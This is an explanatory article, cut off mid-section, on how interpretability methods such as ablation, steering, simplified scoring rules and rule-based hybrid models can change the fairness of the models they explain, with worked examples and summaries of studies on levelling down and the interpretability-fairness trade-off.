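# How interpretability methods can change the fairness of the models they explain

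## What interpretability methods do to a model, and how unfairness is measured

Interpretability researchers try to show people how a machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Fairness researchers study whether those outputs differ between demographic groups, such as whether a lending model approves fewer women than men, or whether a diagnostic model misses more illnesses in Black patients than in white ones. Any such difference, in outputs or in errors, is a disparity. The two fields overlap because many interpretability methods also alter the model they explain, and an alteration can shrink a disparity, enlarge it or shift it onto other people.

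Most people who write on the subject expect interpretability to help fairness, because people who can see how a model works can check it for discrimination. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, lists fairness among the benefits of explanation for this reason. Policy documents also pair the two. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also mention fairness. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, points out that people can find and debate a bias more easily in a model they can read than in a black box.

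*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles and sorts their claims about how explanations improve fairness into seven types. Many of the claims are vague about which kind of fairness they refer to and how an explanation would bring it about. Some articles treat explanation as necessary for fairness and others treat it as sufficient, but the survey gives counterexamples to both. An auditor can compare acceptance rates between groups without any explanation method, and a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair.

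The audit argument also assumes that inspecting a model doesn't change it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, observed that researchers had paid much less attention to how insisting on interpretable rules affects fairness, and proved that for one broad class of simple scoring rules, it does reduce fairness. The same question applies to every interpretability method that changes the model, because the change may affect groups differently regardless of what the method lets an auditor see.

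### Reading a model and changing it

An interpretability method merely reads a model if the model's outputs are the same afterwards. Gradient-based explanations do this. They compute how strongly each input variable affects a particular output, and a saliency map does so for the regions of an image. Perturbation-based explanations change the input and record how the output changes. Fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complicated one, also counts as reading as long as the complicated model still makes the decisions.

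Methods that only read a model have their own fairness problems. Ferry and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which the owner of an unfair model publishes surrogate explanations that look fair, and they cite evidence that explanations fit the model less closely for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the fairness of explanations as a separate field from the fairness of outputs. These faults can mislead an auditor or an applicant, but they don't change the model's decisions.

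A method changes a model if the model's outputs can differ afterwards. The most drastic change is to use a different model, one simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with explaining a black box after training, because after-the-fact explanations can be unreliable. Engineers can also keep the model and prune it by removing components, the parts of a neural network that a researcher can study or alter separately. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, researchers found that a single component was partly responsible for the confusion of female doctors with nurses, so removing it is an obvious thing to try. Engineers can also leave every component in place and edit the network's activity (the signals that pass through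 it as it runs) or its weights (the stored numbers set by training).

The same technique can leave a model unchanged or change it, depending on its use. A bank that replaces its original model with a readable surrogate has changed its model. Ablation, which means switching a component off to see what changes, can be temporary or permanent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) ablated parts of the activity of GPT-2, a small language model, one at a time and compared its outputs before and after to learn how widely each part's influence spread. These ablations were temporary and left the original model intact. An engineer who left the same part off would change the outputs permanently. Laboratory ablations are therefore evidence about how a permanent removal would affect each group, even when the experimenter had no plan to deploy the altered model.

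Deck and colleagues similarly distinguish epistemic goals, where people use explanation to observe a model's fairness, from substantial goals, where they set out to alter it. This distinction is based on people's purposes, but a method can alter a model's fairness even when nobody intends it to.

### The parts of a transformer

Pruning and editing make sense only with some idea of what there is to remove. The usual subject is the transformer, the design behind current language models and many image models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum. It starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then reads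 the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At a given position, leaving out constants and rescaling steps, the sum after the last layer is

$$x = e + \sum_h o_h + \sum_n a_n w_n$$

where $e$ is the starting vector, $o_h$ is the output of attention head $h$, $a_n$ is the strength with which neuron $n$ fires, and $w_n$ is the fixed direction in which that neuron writes.

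An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the vector at one token and writing to the vector at another. In a sentence about a nurse, a head might carry information from the word "nurse" to the position where the model predicts a pronoun. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own term to the sum, so a researcher can delete one head's term without changing the others in that layer. A neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward layer. It responds to a pattern in the vector at its own position by writing to that vector in its own direction. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

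The model turns the final sum into a score for every possible next token, so part of a head's influence on "he" versus "she" is a separate term that one can calculate. The rest is indirect, because later layers use the head's output, and deleting the head also changes what they add. Measuring the full effect of a removal therefore requires running the altered model.

Neurons are awkward to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, as *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, and it need not line up with any single neuron. The standard tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the activity $x$ into many features with only a few active at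 a time. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, and the function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of $W_d$. Training minimises a sum of two terms, which *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) sets out for an autoencoder on the residual stream:

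$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

These dictionaries are large. The GPT-2 autoencoders in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* have about 32,000 features for a 768-dimensional stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions work that found millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The training objective doesn't refer to gender or race. People label a feature a "gender feature" after looking at the text that activates it, and they may miss other things that the same direction does.

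### Ablation and steering

The simplest way to switch a component off is zero ablation, which replaces its output with nothing:

$$o_h \leftarrow 0$$

Pruning a head amounts to making this permanent. The trouble is that later layers learned to work with a sum that contained the head's usual contribution, and without it they may receive vectors unlike any they met in training. Some of the damage then comes from the strangeness of the input and has little to do with the information that the head carried. Mean ablation avoids part of this problem by substituting the head's average output over $N$ reference inputs:

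$$o_h \leftarrow \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} o_h^{(i)}$$

The head then contributes the same vector for every input, so it carries no information about the current one, but that vector still affects the model's output. If nine tenths of the reference photographs show men, the average lies close to the head's usual output for men, and it influences every decision the ablated model makes, including those about women. In fairness work, the choice of reference inputs is therefore part of the intervention.

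Researchers can also ablate features. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* subtracts the chosen features' contributions from the original activity vector at every token, where each contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by its direction. The rest of the vector stays in place, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't get into the model.

Steering adds or subtracts a direction $v$ while the model runs:

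$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from whatever $v$ represents. The direction $v$ can be a feature from an autoencoder or, often, the difference between the model's average activity on two contrasting sets of texts. Steering with a fixed $\alpha$ pushes every input by the same amount, even when the concept is absent, whereas ablating a feature that isn't active does nothing.

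### Two gaps and a benchmark

For models that accept or reject people, two measures do most of the work. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a favourable output, such as an approved loan, and $Y=1$ for a person who really is qualified. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups $a$ and $b$ in the rate of favourable outputs:

$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b) \right|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

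$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, b) \right|$$

With more than two groups, Jabbar Zare and colleagues use the largest difference between any two. The measures can give different results. A model that makes no mistakes has an equal opportunity gap of zero, but its demographic parity gap may be wide if the share of qualified people differs between groups. The equal opportunity gap also depends on a record of who was qualified, so any bias in that record affects the measurement.

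Language models mostly answer questions and write text, so there may be no acceptance rate to compare. A common substitute is *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions, generated from 325 templates about stereotypes documented as harmful. The templates cover nine categories, such as age, religion and disability, and two combinations of categories. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind to talk to the teacher after a maths class. The question is who is bad at maths or, in a paired version, who is good at it, and the possible answers are the girl, the boy or some form of "unknown".

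In the ambiguous version the text stops there, and "unknown" is the only correct answer. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that settles the matter, for example that the boy found the class too easy while the girl was afraid of failing. Across each template the correct answer fits the stereotype exactly half the time. An answer counts as biased if it follows the stereotype: "the girl" for who is bad at maths, "the boy" for who is good. For disambiguated questions the bias score is

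$$s_{\text{DIS}} = 2 \cdot \frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1$$

so it runs from −1, where every answer that names a person goes against the stereotype, to +1, where every one follows it. Papers usually print it as a percentage. For ambiguous questions Parrish and colleagues compute the same ratio from the ambiguous answers and multiply it by the error rate, on the reasoning that a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs:

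$$s_{\text{AMB}} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \left( 2 \cdot \frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1 \right)$$

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 30 of the other 40. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A model that never answers "unknown" and gives the stereotyped answer to 60 of the 100 questions also scores 20%. But the first model's accuracy is 60% and the second's is 0%, because "unknown" is the correct answer to an ambiguous question.

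When the models of 2021 got an ambiguous question wrong, they gave the stereotyped answer between 56% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. They did much better when the text contained clear evidence, but their accuracy was still up to 3.4 percentage points higher when the right answer fit the stereotype. BBQ is still used, but papers report different measures. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), on small language models, reports both bias scores and replaces accuracy with a related measure called F1. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports only the two accuracies, for gender, nationality and religion.

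A bias score near zero is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Parrish and colleagues warn of this because each category rests on only about 25 templates, all about American English-speaking culture. More importantly for ablation, a model that picks among the three answers at random also scores zero, on average, on both kinds of question. So if an ablation destroys a model's ability to read, its bias scores fall to the ideal value. A model that always answers "unknown" gets every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated one wrong. Telling whether an intervention removed a stereotype or only damaged the model therefore requires the disambiguated accuracy as well as the bias score.

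### Gaps that close because everyone does worse

Gap measures have the same weakness, as an invented example shows. A lender's model assesses 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, with 30 qualified applicants in each group. The model accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Engineers then remove a component that seemed to carry information about group membership, and the rates fall to 30% and 20%.

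| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Group A accepted | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Group B accepted | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Demographic parity gap | 20 points | 10 points |
| Qualified people in A accepted | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Qualified people in B accepted | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 20 points | 30 points |

The demographic parity gap has halved, but group A has 20 fewer loans and group B, presumably the group the exercise was meant to help, has 10 fewer. The ratio of B's acceptance rate to A's has improved much less than the gap, from 60% to 67%. The lower rows show that 6 of the 20 loans group A lost had gone to qualified people, compared with 9 of the 10 that group B lost. As a result, the equal opportunity gap has grown by half.

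Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why fairness measures allow it. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be, so a model that accepts everybody and a model that accepts nobody both satisfy it. They object to the usual practice of reporting only the gap between groups' rates and not the rates themselves, because readers then can't work out who gained or lost. They consider gap measures a useful warning that a model treats groups differently, but they object to choosing models by them and propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead.

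This happens in practice. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained image classifiers on a collection of celebrity photographs with a penalty for unequal treatment. As they strengthened the penalty, the equal opportunity gap narrowed, and accuracy fell even for the group that had been worst off to begin with. They recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group. (The rate at which that group's qualified members get a yes would be a poor substitute, since a classifier that says yes to everybody maximises it.)

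Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found the pattern in models that predict income, employment and similar outcomes from US census survey data. One fairness method, which sets separate decision thresholds for each group, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. An auditor who required accuracy to stay within one point of the untreated model's would have rejected nearly all the cases in which the method narrowed a race or sex gap, since only 1.7% of them met that limit.

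Something similar has affected the public. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta runs a system that evens out which groups see housing advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with 36 pairs of identical advertisements, running one of each pair with the system on. The system brought the racial imbalance under the settlement's 10% limit in all 18 tests of race, but it also cut the average number of people who saw an advertisement by 9.82%. In four of six tests with a hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. This loss was avoidable, because splitting the budget equally between groups instead usually reached more people in every group for the same money.

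All three studies concern methods designed to close a gap. Interpretability methods are not designed to do this, so there is even less reason to assume that a narrower gap after an ablation comes from treating anyone better. Removing almost any component makes a model somewhat less accurate, and general damage can narrow a gap by itself. Researchers can test for this with a matched random control, in which they ablate the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers and compare the results. If the random ablation narrows the gap just as much, the components they originally targeted probably had no special role in the disparity.

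## Simplifying a scoring rule so that people can read it

People often make a decision rule readable by having it use less information about each person. A college that ranks applicants on a dozen input variables can keep only two or three of them, or replace the ranking with a short decision tree. Either way, applicants whom the college could have told apart now get the same score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied how this affects a disadvantaged group. In their model, for any rule simplified in this way, some more complex rule would be better for both that group and the college.

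### The model

Each applicant has input variables $x$ and belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function $f(x)$ gives the applicant's true value on whatever the institution wants to select for, such as how well a student would do. Two applicants with the same inputs have the same true value, whichever group they belong to. Every combination of inputs occurs in both groups, but combinations with higher values are rarer in D.

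To make this precise, let $\mu(x,A)$ be the fraction of all applicants who have inputs $x$ and belong to A, and define $\mu(x,D)$ in the same way. The disadvantage condition is that whenever $f(x) > f(x')$,

$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}$$

The ratio of A applicants to D applicants must rise with each step up in true value, which is a stronger requirement than D having a lower average true value.

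A rule sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average true value. The institution admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards, choosing at random within a cell if there are too few places for everyone in it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if at least one cell combines people with different true values and each cell fixes some variables and ignores the rest, as in "good grades, any essay". Dropping variables produces cells of this kind, and so does a decision tree.

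They judge a rule by its efficiency (the average true value of the people it admits) and its equity (the share of those people who come from D). When they compare two rules, the number of places is fixed, so any place D gains is one A loses, and a rule can't look fairer by turning more people away, as the lender's model did in the earlier example.

One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every possible number of places, and better on both for at least one number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule can be strictly improved. They also prove a theorem about rules that ignore group membership and combine people with different true values: splitting the cells of such a rule by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity. (Both proofs assume that different sets of applicants never have the same average value by coincidence.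 Tiny changes to the numbers can guarantee this.)

### An example with grades and essays

Suppose 200 people apply to a college that cares about grades and essays, each of which is either good or bad.

| Grades | Essay | True value | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1.0 | 40 | 10 |
| Good | Bad | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| Bad | Good | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 10 | 40 |

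The ratio of A to D falls from 4 in the top row to 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25, so the disadvantage condition holds.

Now the college stops reading essays, which leaves two cells. The 100 applicants with good grades have an average value of 0.8, and 30 of them are from D. The 100 with bad grades have an average of 0.2, and 70 of them are from D. If the college has 50 places, it fills them at random from the good-grades cell, so on average 15 of the 50 come from D.

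This rule underrates the ten D applicants with good grades and a good essay, whose value is 1.0 but who score only 0.8. Suppose the college puts these ten in a separate cell and admits them first. The other 90 people with good grades have an average value of 0.78, and 20 of them are from D. If there are 50 places, the remaining 40 go to people from this group of 90. The average value of those admitted rises from 0.80 to 0.82, and D's share rises from 30% to about 38%. The new rule is better on both measures when there are fewer than 100 places and identical when there are 100 or more, so it strictly improves on the grades-only rule.

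The college could also split the cells by group. Of the 70 A applicants with good grades, 40 also have a good essay. Of the 30 D applicants with good grades, only 10 do. The average true value in the good-grades cell is therefore 0.829 for A and 0.733 for D. A college that no longer reads essays and wants the strongest class it can get now has a reason to rank A applicants above D applicants with the same grades, which gives all 50 places to A. It had no such reason while it still read the essays, because an applicant's group gave it no extra information.

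With 50 places, the four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Uses group membership | Average true value | Share from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades only | No | 0.80 | 30% |
| Grades and essay | No | 1.00 | 20% |
| Grades only, but D's ten best first | Yes | 0.82 | 38% |
| Grades only, split by group | Yes | 0.83 | 0% |

The second row matters because the full rule is not fairer than the simple one in this case, although the theorem is easy to misread as saying that it is. Reading everyone's essays again would cut D's share from 30% to 20%, because only 10 of the 50 applicants with good grades and a good essay come from D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example, and they acknowledge the intuition that leaving out a variable on which D does badly can help D. The theorem shows that the simple rule is still not the best available compromise. A college that dropped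 the essay to help D would have succeeded, but a different rule would have helped D more and admitted stronger students too.

### Why the theorems hold

The proof that every simple rule can be improved works by splitting a cell that contains both groups and combines people with different true values. In a simple rule, such a cell ignores group membership, so it contains the same combinations of inputs from A as from D, and some of its best applicants must be from D. The proof moves a small random slice of these D applicants into a separate cell. Their true value is above the old cell's average, so they move up the ranking and efficiency rises. Equity rises too, because they are all from D. The example used the same kind of step, except that it moved all ten applicants at once.

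The harder case is a rule that already uses group membership, so that every cell combining different people contains only A applicants or only D applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, for at least one combination of inputs, such a rule must score A applicants above otherwise identical D applicants. The repair depends on those applicants' true value. If that value is at least as high as both scores, some of the D applicants move up. If it is no higher than either score, some of the A applicants move down. If it lies between the two scores, some applicants from each group move into a new cell that gives them their true value.

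These repairs can require randomly assigning people with the same inputs and the same group to different cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example of a rule that nobody can strictly improve without such randomness, though the rule belongs to a class slightly broader than the simple ones. A college would find it awkward to explain a lottery between identical applicants, so the more complex rule may be hard to defend as well as hard to read.

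The theorem about splitting cells has a shorter proof. In any set of two or more input combinations, A has a higher average than D, because under the disadvantage condition A's members are more concentrated in the better combinations and D's in the worse ones. Splitting a cell by group therefore moves its A part up the ranking and its D part down. The rule then admits the cell's A members before its D members, which raises efficiency because the A members are stronger on average, but lowers equity.

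A lower average for D isn't enough to guarantee either result. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which A's average true value is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but among applicants who match on a first credential, those from D are more likely to have a second. If a rule ignores the second credential and splits by group, D's average is higher than A's both among people with the first credential (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). Group membership then counts in D's favour, and no other rule strictly improves on this one. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses inside every subgroup. D is also overrepresented among the very best applicants in this population, so it is debatable whether D is disadvantaged in the relevant sense. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open how far their condition can be weakened.

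### Whether the better rule has to use group membership

In the college example it does. With 100 places, the grades-only rule admits exactly the 100 best applicants. Any rule that is at least as good for every number of places must admit the same 100 people when there are 100 places, so with fewer places it must select from them. If it ignores group, it can only use the essay to do so. Applicants with good grades and a good essay are 20% D, and those with good grades and a bad essay are 40% D, so favoring good essays raises the average value but lowers D's share. The same conflict appears among the applicants with bad grades.

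Not every simple rule has this property. A lottery among all 200 applicants is a simple rule with a single cell, and the college can improve on it without looking at group. It could give priority to ten randomly chosen people with good grades and a good essay and to forty with only a good essay. With 50 places, D's expected share would rise from 50% to 52%, and the average value from 0.50 to 0.52. This improvement depends on the particular numbers. The proof's general method always uses group membership when it starts from a rule that ignores it.

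Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this feature of their model. The full rule $f$ gains nothing from group membership, so the proof uses membership mainly to undo harm that the simplification caused. The groups also needn't be legally protected. D might be people from poor districts or weak schools, which many institutions already take into account. Where a law does forbid using group membership, they argue that lawmakers still need to know the prohibition's drawbacks.

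In the example, a ban on using group membership rules out both the split rule, which gives D no places, and the repaired rule, which gives D 38%. That leaves the college with the grades-only rule at 30% and the full rule at 20%, so the simpler rule gives D more places. For a lender or employer who may not use race or sex, then, the theorem shows only that a readable rule and a complicated one may both be worse for the disadvantaged group than a rule the law forbids. It doesn't show that the readable rule is worse for that group than the complicated one.

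Banning the use of group membership doesn't remove the incentive to use it either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their result with "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks grew significantly where these policies came into force. A leading interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record used race as a clue to it, even though US law forbids hiring by race. The comparison is suggestive at best. The policies were meant to help people with records, not to make hiring decisions easier to understand, and callback rates don't show employers' reasons.

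The incentive can even be strong enough for an institution to use group membership instead of a real qualification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a case in which applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three credentials. Suppose each A applicant has a 90% chance of having each credential, each D applicant has a 10% chance, and the groups are equal in size. An institution has places for half of the applicants and can check only one thing about each person. If it checks one credential and admits those who have it, about 91% of those admitted will be qualified. If it checks group membership and admits everyone in A, about 97% will be qualified. Group membership has no effect on anyone's true value here, but it predicts all three credentials, while any one credential predicts the other two less well.

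### How far the result extends

Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proved a similar theorem without the disadvantage condition and with a different measure of fairness. Equity in the original model counts places and ignores who deserved them, so even a perfectly accurate rule may score badly on it. Agarwal's measure counts mistakes:

$$\text{unfairness} = \alpha\,FN_D + \beta\,FP_A + \gamma\,FN_A + \delta\,FP_D \qquad (\gamma \le \alpha,\ \delta \le \beta)$$

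$FN_D$ is the expected fraction of good applicants from D whom the rule rejects, and $FP_A$ is the expected fraction of bad applicants from A whom it accepts. $FN_A$ and $FP_D$ are the same quantities with the groups exchanged. The conditions on the weights mean that a mistake that disadvantages D counts at least as much as the corresponding mistake that disadvantages A.

With this measure, for any simplification of the kind that Kleinberg and Mullainathan study, there is a more complex rule that is fairer, more accurate and no worse in equity. If the simplified rule ignores group membership, the more complex rule also strictly improves equity. Agarwal can drop the disadvantage condition in that case because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof used it only for rules that already separate the groups.

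The new measure makes the theorem less surprising, though. As Agarwal notes, when all four weights are equal, optimising for fairness is the same as optimising for accuracy. A more accurate rule is then fairer by definition, and we already knew that a more complex rule can be more accurate. The theorem is more informative when the weights strongly favour D. Agarwal's better rule also works by promoting some D applicants at random, so a ban on using group membership would block it too.

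Neither theorem covers linear rules, which multiply each input variable by a weight and add the results. This is a serious gap because the readable rules that doctors and courts use are often linear points systems. A points system can give many different scores, so it doesn't sort people into a few cells as the theorems require. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe the linear case as an open question.

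Both models also assume that the true values are known. A real college has to estimate them from past students, and it can't learn much from a cell of ten people. Designers often choose a simpler model for this reason, since a complex one may fit noise in the data. In both models, one simple rule decides every case. Hybrid models instead combine readable rules with a black box, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues found that they use the readable rules more often for some groups than for others.

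### Readable rules on real data

The theorems compare a simple rule with the best possible rule, but in practice people compare the rules they can find, and the results vary. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that measured complexity by the number of input variables and tracked how the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps changed with it. The effect on these gaps depended mainly on how group membership, the other variables and the outcome were correlated. When group membership was even moderately correlated with the outcome, including it as an input made the disparity much larger, so the simpler model without it was fairer. They conclude that the trade-off between interpretability and fairness depends on the data, and that the results might not carry over to other definitions of interpretability.

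Some evidence also points in the other direction. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes experiments that increased the complexity of models trained on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. The results suggest that added complexity may help the worst-off group more than it helps the average person. If so, simplifying a model would harm that group the most.

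Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, measured more directly what is lost when a model is made readable. They trained decision trees at most three levels deep, using an optimisation method that searches for the most accurate tree whose disparity stays under a chosen limit. They compared these trees with random forests, neural networks and other models adjusted with standard fairness methods. The data were COMPAS, a US census dataset on income and a German dataset on credit. To compare readability across types of model, they counted the parameters each model needs for one prediction. A full tree with two levels of questions needs 7, while the random forest for the census data needs 273,861.

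On data held back from training, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees at the same level of disparity. This average covers only the levels of disparity that both kinds of model reached. The trees consistently came close to full parity, while the other methods rarely did. On COMPAS, no neural network had a disparity below 0.15, so the trees couldn't be compared with neural networks below that level.

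This doesn't mean that readable models are naturally fairer. Jo and colleagues attribute the low disparities to their method, which sets a hard limit on disparity during training, while the other methods only push the model towards fairness. A complex model trained under the same limit might do as well or better, as one would expect from the theorem. A narrow gap can also come from a poor model, and the COMPAS trees were 55% to 68% accurate. Computing time was also a limit, as many of the three-level trees hadn't reached a proven optimum after three hours, and the team trained on only 2,700 people for the census data.

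Fairness methods can themselves make a model harder to read. Some of them transform each person's data to remove information about group membership, and the result is a list of numbers that no longer stand for anything recognisable. Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, found a way to keep the numbers meaningful. Their network produces a correction $w$ for each person and adds it to the original inputs:

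$$z = x + w$$

Because $w$ has one entry for each input variable, anyone can see how far the method has moved, for example, a law student's admission test score or a defendant's number of prior crimes.

They applied this constraint to four existing methods and compared the fairness of each with that of its unconstrained version. In nearly every comparison they found no statistically significant difference. The exception was one ranking method on data about law students, with race as the protected attribute. There, the readable version's accuracy was more equal across the two groups, but the unreadable version came closer to giving the protected group its proportional share of the top places.

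The comparison used 15 test samples for each pair, so it could have missed small differences. The theorems also don't cover this kind of readability, because a correction vector doesn't combine different people into one cell or drop any variable, and the classifier that uses the corrected data can still be a neural network. So the study is evidence that some ways of making a model more readable reduce its fairness little, if at all, but it isn't evidence against the theorems. Readable corrections can also be hard to make sense of, because different methods often changed the same variable in different directions and by different amounts.

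Points systems, which the theorems leave out, now have a test of their own. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, asked how much fairness varies among rules that are about equally accurate. Such a collection of near-equivalent rules is called a Rashomon set. There can be far too many to list, so they solved an optimisation problem instead:

$$\min_h\ d(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(h) \le s, \quad \text{error}(h) \le \text{error}^{*} + \epsilon$$

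Here $d(h)$ is the signed demographic parity gap under rule $h$, $s$ is the largest size allowed, and $\text{error}^{*}$ is the lowest error that any rule of that type achieves. Minimising and maximising $d$ gives the range of possible disparities.

Points systems and decision diagrams (a relative of decision trees) within one percentage point of the best accuracy varied widely in fairness. Some strongly favoured the protected group, and others put it at a significant disadvantage. This is possible because two rules that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about as many as 20% of them. Tighter size limits narrowed the range of fairness, and Langlade and colleagues report that these limits may harm some subgroups more than others. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorems, although the reason here is more general. A size limit removes possible rules, including some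 fair ones. The accuracy figures come from the training data, so a rule that looks both fair and accurate there might do worse on new people.

One of their points systems, which predicts who will default on a credit card, shows a benefit of readability. It adds 5 points for each of two recent late payments, 2 points for an older one, and 2 points for being a woman. Anyone who reads the list can see the points for being a woman, and the system did predict default more often for women than for men, by 4.6 percentage points. The system also resembles the simplified rule in the splitting theorem, which counts group membership against people, but the example doesn't show that simplification caused the extra points for women.

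A company whose hiring rule disadvantages a protected group may defend it in law as a business necessity, partly by showing that no less discriminatory rule would serve the same purpose. Langlade and colleagues can compute whether a less discriminatory rule of a given type, size and accuracy exists, at least on the training data. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) offers a statistical test of whether an algorithm already in use could be made both fairer and more accurate, and applies it to a healthcare algorithm. Langlade and colleagues' search needs records of group membership to measure the disparity, but the resulting rule can score people without them. A company could therefore use that rule even where the law forbids the kind of improvement that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof relies on.

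## Models built to be readable: rule-based hybrids and concept bottlenecks

Designers who want readable decisions without giving up a complex model's accuracy can use a hybrid model, which applies short rules to the people they fit and a black box to everyone else. The theorem about simple rules doesn't cover hybrid models. A concept bottleneck model, which usually works on images, uses a neural network to score named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and must base its prediction on those scores. The scores can reveal much more about a person's gender than the concepts' names suggest.

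### A rule list for defendants

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, trained a hybrid on COMPAS to predict which defendants would reoffend within two years. It works down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. If the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict reoffending.
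3. If the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

The three rules decide 42.7% of cases, and the full hybrid classifies 68.1% of the people held out from training correctly, more than the random forest does alone. Ferry and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rules' simplicity, which reduces overfitting.

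A 35-year-old with two prior crimes can read the rule that applied, check the record and dispute the count, but a 22-year-old with no record has no rule to read, because none covers anyone under 24. The rules predict no reoffending only for people aged 30 or over. They don't include race, but if one racial group in the data is younger than another, the random forest will probably decide more of the younger group's cases.

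### Unequal access to the rules

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality with two quantities. A group's interpretability coverage is the share of its members whose cases the rules decide, and the interpretability coverage disparity is the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered groups:

$$\text{IC}_p = \frac{\text{members of group } p \text{ decided by rules}}{\text{members of group } p}, \qquad \text{ICD} = \max_p \text{IC}_p - \min_p \text{IC}_p$$

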